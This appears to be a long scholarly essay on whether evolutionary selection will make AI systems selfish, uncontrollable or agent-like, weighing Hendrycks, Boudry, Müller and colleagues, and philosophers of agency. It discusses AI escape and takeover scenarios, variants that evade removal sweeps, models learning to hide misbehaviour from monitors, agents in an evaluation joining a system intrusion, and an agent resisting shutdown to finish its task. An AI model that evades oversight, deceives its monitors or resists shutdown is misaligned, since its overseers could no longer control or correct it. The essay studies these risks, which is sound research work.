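Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces is enough to put the outcome beyond anyone's control. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agents only not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes get better results. Customers who care mainly about results will switch to them, and other developers will imitate them. The first company can keep its own agents within the law, but it cannot stop them from losing customers to the rival's.

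Companies could gradually stop overseeing AI agents. A company that starts using an agent may check everything it does. If months pass without a correction, the checks begin to look like a waste of money, and competitors that have dropped them can work faster. Hendrycks expects companies to hand over larger and vaguer tasks as this continues, until AI systems help develop the next generation of AI systems.

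Hendrycks counts almost any resemblance between successive systems as inheritance. Developers may copy a model's weights, reuse its training data, or imitate a rival's product. Microsoft, for example, replaced its browser Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. On this definition, AI systems are certain to inherit something. But a harmful trait can build up only if later systems inherit that trait, and developers who notice it may be able to remove it.

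Hendrycks uses "selfish" just as broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, intended or not. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more offspring whether or not it understands why. By the same standard, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. Many such systems would spread because customers find them useful, so the spread of "selfish" AI would not necessarily mean the spread of deceptive or dangerous AI. Whether deceptive systems spread depends on whether deception gains them more customers than it loses.

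### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make them selfish. Dog breeds also meet the conditions, yet many became meek and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without human guidance.

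Populations that are domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and armed forces could breed AI systems to kill. But when a domesticated population has a dangerous trait, it is usually because of something the breeders wanted or failed to notice.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition generally makes products more dangerous. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe, and regulators and courts can make accidents expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

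These examples show that competition alone is not enough to favour dangerous products. They are less reassuring about AI, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an agent that breaks the law undetected may profit its owner while harming people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI could be harder to regulate than aircraft because it is opaque and has many uses. Whether competition favours safe agents will depend largely on whether the people who choose them can detect the harm and have to bear the consequences.

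Breeding can also produce unwanted traits while humans remain in control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, as Boudry and Friederich do, that nothing in AI's development favours a desire for domination. It argues that flattery is a likelier danger, because people select AI systems that please their users. A system that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs could make their thinking more extreme.

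### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Evolvable AI* by two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. Tierra was a small ecosystem in this sense, although Ray kept its programs inside a simulated computer.

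Müller and colleagues do not claim that AI systems already evolve in an ecosystem, but they think research is moving that way and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues also expect evolution to make AI dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates this with the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

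Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Feral animals descend from domesticated ones but reproduce without human control, and Boudry sees no AI systems doing so. He accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues that the April paper exaggerates how close it is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July that experts consider the collapse of human society possible, so policy should address the worst case. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that policymakers following such a rule would weigh the dangers of a technology but not the harm from doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how well breeding describes what is happening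 now and how long that description will remain accurate.

### Many breeders or an ecology

Many people already copy and alter models that developers have released for download. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may favour docile models, but later users can undo that choice by favouring other traits. A social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers.

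Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of people with no common plan produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Dogs developed in many directions because breeders wanted different things, and Boudry thinks a similar variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If criminals breed a model for attacks, the harm comes from their intentions rather than from blind evolution.

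This variety helps less when the choosers share a preference. If some users want jokes and others want tax advice, their preferences make models diverge. But if nearly all of them prefer cheaper models, low cost will spread everywhere, along with any trait that usually accompanies it, even one that nobody wants. The process is better described as breeding than as natural selection when the choosers, however many there are, would notice an unwanted trait and choose against it.

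### Whether selecting for ability weakens control

Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits, such as milk or fur, that do not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI is different because people will probably select it for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive them and escape. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

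Selection for one trait can change another that is linked to it. In software agents, ability and controllability may be linked, because skill at writing software can help an agent get around restrictions. Selecting for ability could then make agents harder to control. Greater ability does not always weaken control, however. Skill at chess, for example, does not help a chess program get around restrictions.

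In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect with two other traits. Their market had twenty agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version, they paid 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

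At first, agents in the market that charged for tokens wrote an average of 309 tokens per answer. At that length they lost 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in five rounds. By the last round they wrote only 160 tokens per answer, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In the market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The team also ran a control in which they removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance. Since it did not fall, the rewriting of prompts does not explain the collapse in the market that charged for tokens.

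Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less made more mistakes, although neither the payment rule nor the people who wrote it penalised accuracy. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this. The market was unusually lenient about mistakes, since customers who can check an answer will not keep paying for wrong ones. But customers may be unable to check how controllable an agent is.

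Müller and colleagues raise a similar problem in their reply, which is that breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and this may not reveal rare failures. If an agent fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem, yet a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred failures. Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way, and that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding their genetics. The precedent is only partly comforting, because potato breeders often produced poisonous plants by accident, as Boudry and Friederich mention.

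Deception would make testing harder still. Boudry points out that for deception to evolve, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers retrain models they catch misbehaving. This retraining works against detectable deception but favors any that developers cannot detect.

### Imperfect removal and resistance

Antibiotics promote resistance because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that imperfect attempts to control AI reproduction would likewise favour systems that can escape control. Boudry agrees that this would happen if AI systems went feral.

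Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across a network, and defenders sweep the network once a week. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that hides better. The variant starts with 100 copies. Each copy that survives a sweep leaves twenty copies by the next one, so on average the number of ordinary copies falls by 80% a week while the number of variant copies doubles. After four weeks the population has shrunk to about 3,200, half of them the variant. The sweeps seem to be working, but from then on the variant is the majority and keeps doubling.

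Human control over AI reproduction can be slightly less than complete, although the institute concludes that it must be complete. If the sweeps removed 96% of the variant, each of its copies would leave an average of 0.8 copies a week, and both types would die out. Defenders can miss some copies, but they must keep every variant below one new copy per existing copy, including variants that have not appeared yet. A population has more chances to produce a new variant the larger it is and the longer it lasts.

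Harsher penalties for misbehaviour do not necessarily make AI systems more obedient. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can obey, pretend to obey or evade control. In the model, when evaluation is imperfect, weak penalties do not discourage misbehaviour, and very strong ones make pretence or evasion more advantageous than obedience. Genuine obedience spreads only when penalties are intermediate. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

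### What computer viruses can teach

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest parallel to feral AI. The contest between virus writers and defenders has lasted for decades without a permanent victory for either side or a true catastrophe. Boudry expects a similar contest over feral AI, in which well-behaved AI systems would help the defenders, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

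Success against malware does not show that defenders could contain programs that adapt by themselves, because people supplied nearly all of malware's improvements. Boudry and Friederich themselves call most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection, since the viruses have no source of variation. The history of malware also gives little reason to expect that self-copying programs on real networks will soon start to evolve.

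The comparison with parasites holds only while AI depends on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI population that can maintain itself would survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that needs human help to recover from failures cannot drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population also weakens the AI. This limit does not apply to AI that can recover alone. Boudry notes that humans are an exception to the general rule, since they have driven several species of large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would have to contend with domesticated AI.

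### What an evolving population would still need

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI models can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite this ability as evidence that the threat is near, but acknowledge that it is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

AI agents can also act outside human control without evolving. Lo and Zhao recount that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

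A population of self-copying agents could evolve only if the copies differed in ways that their own copies inherit. These differences could be in the weights or in the accompanying prompts, memories and tools. But if an agent saves a useful discovery in its memory and then copies only its weights, it doesn't pass the discovery on.

The copying would also have to continue for many generations. Agents might need fewer than Avida's programs did, because a language model can make large, deliberate changes to its own instructions. But a better variant still needs time to spread, and later improvements can build on it only if it survives.

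Every copy needs a computer to run on. A small virus can run almost unnoticed on an ordinary machine, but the most capable AI models need expensive hardware. If agents lose machines faster than they find new ones, their lineage dies out, however capable they are. Domesticated animals face a comparable problem. Domestication can limit an animal's ability to thrive in nature, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, although some populations have gone feral.

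*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that, even if AI systems design their own successors, people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. During that period, people would control selection but not the design of new variants.

Lo and Zhao ask whether this kind of dependence would make AI helpful. In their model, helping people slows an AI lineage's growth. If a more prosperous human population then supports all AI systems equally, rivals that don't help get the same benefit without growing more slowly. The helpful lineage gains an advantage only if people favour it in particular, for instance by restoring it after a failure that affects many systems at once.

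Suppose a helpful lineage grows by 10% a month and a self-serving one by 20%, and once a year a failure shuts down both. If people then restore 80% of the helpful lineage and 20% of the self-serving one, the helpful lineage ends the year 2.5 times as large as it began and the self-serving one 1.8 times. If people cannot tell them apart and restore half of each, the self-serving lineage grows to 4.5 times its original size and the helpful one to 1.6 times. The self-serving lineage also outgrows the helpful one if people can tell them apart but it learns to restore 60% of its own copies, which makes it 5.3 times as large.

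Helpful behaviour could also disappear because identifying helpful systems takes effort. Everyone benefits from that effort, including people who make none, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that even if selection preserves some helpfulness, it may not be enough for people to survive.

### A simulation of 512 users

AI assistants can also spread without copying themselves, because people imitate one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could switch to the set-ups of more successful users. Each assistant was based on one of three language models and was either selfish, putting its own user first, or collective, putting the group first.

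The researchers had each model write strategies for three games in plain language and then translate them into code. They generated 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. In each round of the public goods game, every player has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Everyone gets two units if they all contribute and one if nobody does. But a player in a group of four gets back only half of their own contribution, and a player in a group of 64 gets back about 3%. The other two games were about preventing a shared disaster and harvesting a shared resource.

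In each generation, every assistant played four games, each lasting 20 rounds, in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 50% if both did equally well, and 73% if the other user got the best possible payoff and they got the worst. Users also occasionally switched at random. The team ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100. Welfare in the table is 0% for the lowest possible total payoff and 100% for the highest.

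| Game | Collective assistants, groups of 4 | Collective assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think collective assistants did better in small groups because some of those groups contained no selfish assistants. If half of all assistants are collective, a collective assistant's three partners in a group of four will all be collective about one time in eight. In a group of 64, this almost never happens.

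In large groups, each user copied what seemed to work, and the results were bad for nearly everyone. Many independent breeders therefore do not guarantee an outcome that any of them wants. The selfish assistants served their users rather than themselves, however, so the simulation supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce harm that nobody controls, but not the further claim that AI will come to promote its own spread.

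The set-up also allowed little evolution. Users who switched received a strategy from the existing collection, so strategies could not improve from one generation to the next. The researchers had supplied the selfish attitude from the start. Assistants were anonymous, could not communicate and had only two actions, while users had no brand loyalty and paid nothing to switch. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, although large groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues present their results as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

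### Thresholds for evolvability

A regulator would need a way to tell when breeding is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply to Boudry, propose an "evolvability risk assessment". It would examine a model together with the software around it and ask whether the whole system has five properties:

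- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Later versions keep changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights.
- It can produce new variants, for example by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or the ability to evade controls.
- It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computing or an institution's systems.

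Apart from outside access, these properties are roughly Lewontin's conditions plus the ability to reproduce without help. An agent could have all of them and still be less capable than a chatbot that has few.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of every prompt, memory, tool library and set of weights, much like the version history that Git keeps for code. Developers would also have to meet fixed conditions before release. They would have to prevent agents from obtaining cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision, give each variant a signature that the developer could revoke, and test whether agents still accept being shut down in unfamiliar situations.

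These conditions limit what an agent may do and how developers must build and test it, but they do not measure how close a system is to evolving. Developers could usefully measure how many working copies each copy leaves in a contained test, and whether a change in one agent is still present several generations later. The conditions would also restrict only the developers who follow them. Someone who downloads a model can remove its signature and stop keeping records, and even Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose.

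## Whether selection among programs produces agents

A parasite in Tierra only executes a call that makes the computer search neighbouring memory for a matching template. It is easy to describe the parasite as an agent that looks for a host, borrows its code and tries to spread. People use the same kind of language when they argue about whether escaped AI systems that evolved would seek their own spread. Whether this language fits depends on what an agent is, and philosophers set quite different requirements for agency.

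### Prediction, purpose and self-maintenance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation.

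Dennett holds that something really has beliefs if the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, reliably predicts its behaviour in many circumstances. Agency in this sense is a matter of degree. The stance works very well for people, less well for clams and thermostats, and has some use even for lightning, which an electrician told Dennett "always wants to find the best way to ground".

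A Tierra parasite has very little agency. If we treat it as an agent that wants to reproduce (the intentional stance), we correctly predict that it will reproduce when a host is nearby. But we would also expect a parasite without a host to stop making useless calls for a host's copying code, since each failure moves it closer to removal. Parasites make the calls anyway. If we instead predict a parasite's behavior from what its code is built to do (the design stance), we get both cases right. The DenZuk virus is slightly more like an agent because it searched for its rival Brain and overwrote it, but this too was a fixed routine. A popular fork is hardly an agent at all, because stored code does nothing to spread itself, and predicting whether people will fork Linux Mint again requires considering what those people want.

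Samir Okasha's account depends on why something has its traits. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses biologists' habit of saying that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The bees don't want this, and biologists are describing the behaviour's evolutionary function as though it were the bees' goal. This is an as-if goal, which people ascribe to the bees because selection has shaped them to behave as though they pursued it.

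Okasha argues that describing an organism as an agent makes sense only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one goal, its fitness. The parasite has much of this unity, since measuring itself, requesting memory and calling for copying all help to produce another parasite. However, Ray wrote most of these steps into its ancestor, and selection only kept them. A virus has less unity if it carries a destructive part, which serves the person who wrote it and may get the virus noticed. A fork's features mostly serve its users and developers, and nobody knows how many of those features survive because they led people to copy earlier versions.

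The philosopher Denis Walsh starts from what organisms do to stay alive. He states that "organisms are fundamentally purposive entities" (quoted in John Templeton Foundation, 2023), and Buskell and Currie, in *Forces, Friction and Fractionation*, describe this as the basis of his whole picture of biology. The related theory of autonomy centers on self-maintenance. A bacterium's membrane, for example, holds in the chemistry that builds and repairs the membrane. According to Virenque and Mossio, this mutual dependence of whole and parts distinguishes living beings from machines.

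None of the three kinds of program maintains itself in this way. A parasite damaged by a flipped bit does not repair itself. A virus's file lasts because the disk stores it. A fork is repaired by its developers, and CrunchBang ended when its developer stopped working on it, so if anything here maintains itself, it is the project together with its people.

Some philosophers of biology doubt that this kind of agency explains anything. *Biological agency* argues that there is no evidence that organisms have any capacity that ordinary mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain. Even if that is right, bacteria repair themselves, unlike the parasitic programs in Tierra.

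### The argument from selection to agency

The case for thinking that selection turns programs into agents has four steps:

1. Selection retains traits that help programs get copied.
2. Over many generations, these traits accumulate.
3. The resulting program behaves as if it sought its own spread.
4. Behaving in this way is agency, or close enough to it.

The first step does little more than describe selection. Experiments with Tierra and Avida support the second step for digital organisms, but nobody has shown it for computer viruses on real networks. The other two steps are less certain.

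The third step could mean only that the program has its traits because they helped earlier copies spread, which is true of anything that cumulative selection has produced. It could also mean that the program will do whatever its spread requires, but this does not follow. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day as the light changes. They benefit from something that normally accompanies the light, probably safety from predators. Under an artificial lamp, they would presumably follow the light even into danger. Selection gave them a response to light that used to help them survive, but this is different from having survival as an aim.

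The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for telling goal-directed behaviour from habit. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and experimenters then make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. In the second, experimenters change which action produces the reward, to see whether the rat can learn the new connection.

Tierra's hyper-parasites accidentally changed the result of the parasites' calls, which now produced hyper-parasites instead of parasites. The parasites kept calling and died out, so they failed Dickinson's second test, which requires an agent to learn how its actions are connected to their results. Okasha considers this test too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn such connections. Okasha's own, vaguer standard is that behaviour must be so flexible and complex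 that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. The parasite fails this too, because its 45 instructions and Tierra's rules explain everything it does.

Selection can produce more flexible programs if the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks, as they did for the organisms in Network Tierra once their sensory cells supplied good information.

On the fourth step, Dennett holds that there is no sharp line between real goals and as-if goals. Okasha thinks this may be true but points out that some cases can still be clearly on one side or the other. *Portia* spiders seem to plan detours around obstacles to reach their prey, but experiments showed they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines. Someone who credited the spider with a plan would be wrong about how it works, and would probably mispredict what it does when the lines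 are misleading.

A Tierra parasite can still be called an agent, but the word then no longer implies that the parasite will find new ways around obstacles. That ability is what makes the idea of an evolved AI agent alarming. Anyone who shows that a program behaves as if it had goals, and then predicts that it will resist resourcefully, has changed the meaning of "agent".

### What goals add to a causal explanation

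Someone who doubts that it is useful to call programs agents can point out that we can follow every instruction a Tierra program executes, which leaves nothing for a goal to explain. In 2009 Godfrey-Smith charged that biologists who treat evolved things as agents show "Darwinian Paranoia". Dennett replied, according to *Agential thinking*, that Godfrey-Smith had given neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument for this charge. Okasha mentions that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, which is another reason for caution.

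Dennett's main defence is that a complete causal account can miss a pattern. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage that compares a Martian, who predicts human affairs from physics alone, with an Earthling, who predicts them from beliefs and desires. The Earthling's prediction comes true, however complicated the physical events that the Martian has to trace. Many different particle movements would have led to the same outcome, and the person's goal is what they have in common. This is why Dennett says in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that a system qualifies "whatever its innards".

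Treating programs as agents might also have helped when Charles Ofria used a test to try to stop Avida programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The programs first evolved to stop copying during the test, and then to speed up only some of the time. A perfect trace of the first trick would not have suggested the second. Someone who asked what a program would do if it wanted to pass the test and still copy itself quickly might well have expected another trick.

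The prediction works, but it concerns what selection will produce next. No single program invented a second trick. One could also make the same prediction without mentioning goals, by saying that selection favours anything that passes the test and copies itself quickly.

Okasha thinks it is informative to describe organisms as having goals. A function belongs to a single trait, such as a meerkat's warning call, whereas a goal belongs to the whole meerkat. Ascribing a goal therefore means claiming that the traits work together, a real pattern that a list of functions would leave out. The claim can be false, depending on which whole is said to have the goal.

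### Which thing would be the agent

Copies of a program inherit its code. Boudry treats genes, the nearest equivalent of code in organisms, as the ultimate holders of interests in evolution. But code does nothing until a computer runs it, so it is a poor candidate for an agent if agents have to act.

A running copy acts, and it resembles an organism more than the alternatives do. A review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that organisms are the main examples of biological agents because, unlike genes or groups, they usually have unity of purpose. In Tierra, however, it can be hard to say where one running copy ends and another begins. Once a hyper-parasite has captured a parasite's processor, one can no longer use the parasite's own code to predict what that processor will do.

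A lineage of programs is unlikely to be an agent, because its members compete with one another for memory and do not coordinate. Although the lineage is what changed when programs evolved a second way past Ofria's test, it was probably not trying to get past it. A population is even less likely to be an agent, since it may contain both parasites and the hosts that resist them.

### Conflict among the parts

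Even an organism can have parts that work against each other. Okasha describes a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, but the variant spreads because more of the surviving sperm carry it. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the ant's own survival does not explain all of the ant's behaviour.

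Most organisms suppress such conflicts, for example by giving both copies of a chromosome an equal chance of reaching the next generation. Programs may have no such safeguards. A conflict could arise between the Pinfi virus and the worms it infected and travelled inside. Suppose a worm carrying a quiet strain of a virus leaves two copies of itself a day, both infected. A more active strain also infects one ordinary program a day, but this attracts attention, so the worm leaves only 1.5 copies.

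The worm's code leaves 2 copies when the worm carries the quiet strain of the virus and 1.5 when it carries the active strain. The virus itself leaves 2.5 copies as the active strain, but only 2 as the quiet one. No single goal explains the infected worm's behaviour, because selection on the virus's code favours the active strain and selection on the worm's code opposes it. If the virus could travel only inside worms, the active strain would leave 1.5 copies and the conflict would disappear, since selection favours the same traits in parts that can be copied only together.

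### How a group becomes an individual

Separate organisms have sometimes become so closely tied that they formed a new kind of individual. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and two microbes merged to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions in individuality. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that the groups themselves must meet Lewontin's conditions, which means they must vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups.

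This raises a puzzle like that of the first replicator. Selection among groups could improve how groups reproduce, but it cannot begin until they reproduce somehow. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first provide a way for groups to reproduce, and calls this ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria might form mats around separate reeds in a pond. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from, so the mats have offspring even though the bacteria have no means of reproducing as a group.

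Rainey also reports an experiment with red and green bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent protein. The researchers put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each to fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds, because they grew faster. When the researchers chose the most evenly mixed communities, mixed communities survived.

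Selection among groups can therefore outweigh selection among their members. But these communities were not yet individuals, since the researchers did all the copying and set the standard for selection. Rainey expects further selection to favour interactions between the two types that keep the mixture stable, so communities would eventually need less outside help.

Groups of programs have not evolved into single agents. Tierra's 61-instruction programs could reproduce only next to one another, but cheaters could exploit them. A Linux distribution comes closer, because anyone who forks it copies thousands of packages together. But each package can also spread through other distributions, so its success does not depend on the success of the distribution as a whole.

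### Humans and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI systems might undergo such a transition together. AI would coordinate behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They compare this to the merger of two microbes, one of which gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other to its mitochondria, which supply energy. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because people made AI and it did not begin as an independent lineage.

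*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls the idea that people and AI could form a new individual speculative but lists some early signs. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide things. These signs show dependence, which is not enough, because people also depend on farming and language without forming a new individual with either.

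In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that AI systems that persist without reproducing, as today's language models mostly do, can change the conditions under which humans evolve. But selection can act fully on human–AI pairs only if the pairs have offspring. This might happen if AI lineages began to reproduce and became partners of human lineages, or if every child received an AI system derived from its parents' systems.

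Present-day chatbots are far from the family version. Parents and children may use the same chatbot, but so do millions of strangers, because a company supplies it to everyone. The network program that fetched a master version from a server was similar. A child's AI is no more like the parents' than like anyone else's, so there is no heredity for selection to act on.

Rainey's other example, a business, seems more realistic. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, copying it to a new company would make that company resemble the old one, even with new staff. Competition might favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful copies. But if the owner also sold the AI system to rivals, the system could spread while the original company failed, and their interests would diverge like those of the virus and the worm.

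A transition would leave the parts less independent. Cells in a body lost most of their freedom to reproduce, and mitochondria lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, because selection acting on the combined entity would not favour the partner that came first. Hochberg is less worried, describing such a change as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a collection containing Rainey's 2023 paper, considers this kind of scenario more speculative than the collection's other lines of research.

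If a person and an AI together became a new evolutionary individual, that individual would not necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that the two would also have to maintain and revise a shared body of memories and other representations, with each able to change what the other does with them. A navigation app, for example, can be indispensable to a driver and still be an outside aid. Nobody has shown that existing systems meet Shi's requirement.

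### Goals without selection

The question so far has been whether selection is enough to produce agents. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that it is also necessary for the kind of goals that make people fear AI. He distinguishes two senses of "goal": evolved creatures have lasting drives that apply in every context, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while digital systems have narrow targets that apply only in particular contexts.

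Boudry argues that evolved creatures differ from language models in having a "locus of interest", meaning something whose survival depends on the outcome through differential replication. A moth with deceptive wing markings knows nothing about them, but genes for better markings leave more copies. According to Boudry, a language model that deceives a user gains nothing comparable, so it shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romantic feelings.

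This may understate how much a model's behavior affects whether developers build new models from it. If misleading or flattering answers attract users, developers may build more new models from the one that gave them. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on such things as parameters rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures". But a model's parameters are its weights, which its copies inherit much as organisms inherit genes. There is a better reason to doubt that training creates an evolutionary interest. Training mostly adjusts one set of weights instead of letting rival sets leave different numbers of copies, so most of the change counts as editing in the terms of the Price equation.

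Boudry's opponents do not think that a goal needs this kind of history. Müller and colleagues hold that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Boudry quotes, defends talk of AI drives because it is "useful and predictive". This is essentially the test in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which ascribes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict what it does. Dennett's example is a chess computer that will not take a knight because it would then lose a rook. Its programmers gave it the aim of winning, and it changes its plan when an opponent blocks it.

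Okasha suggests a stricter test, by which a system has a goal if an inner state represents the target and helps to bring it about. For instance, the system might compare this state with the actual situation and act to reduce the difference. Engineers can build such a mechanism, and training might produce one, without a population of competing copies. Selection among copies is therefore not necessary for goals by this test. It is not sufficient either, because Tierra's parasites evolved through it but have no such inner state.

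Selection still affects which goals a program is likely to have. Programs that have competed to be copied will tend to have traits that promote copying, whereas a model trained to write software will tend to do whatever earned reward in training. Boudry is therefore right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect a drive to survive or dominate.

But a system can have a reason to preserve itself without any such drive. An agent with a week-long task cannot finish it if someone shuts it down on the third day, so one that plans well might try to prevent the shutdown. Whether it would depends on its training and its other goals. Boudry's remark that AI systems "just sit there" when nobody asks them anything is little reassurance about an agent that already has a task.

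Boudry has a stronger point about unity. Drexler describes AI systems made up of dozens of models that start up when needed, do one job and disappear, so no lasting entity exists to have drives. Such a system could still behave in a quite goal-directed way during a task, even if nothing in it carries the goal over to the next one.

### Consciousness and moral status

None of these accounts of agency requires consciousness. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett as saying that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. Okasha allows an inner state to represent a goal without conscious thought, and Boudry credits genes with interests although they have no experiences.

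An evolutionary interest is different from an interest that matters morally. Deleting every copy of a Tierra parasite ends its lineage, which is against its interests in Boudry's sense. Whether the deletion harms anyone depends on whether the parasite can suffer or enjoy anything, and its success in copying itself is no evidence that it can. A conscious program's suffering would matter even if the program had never reproduced and did not descend from programs that had.
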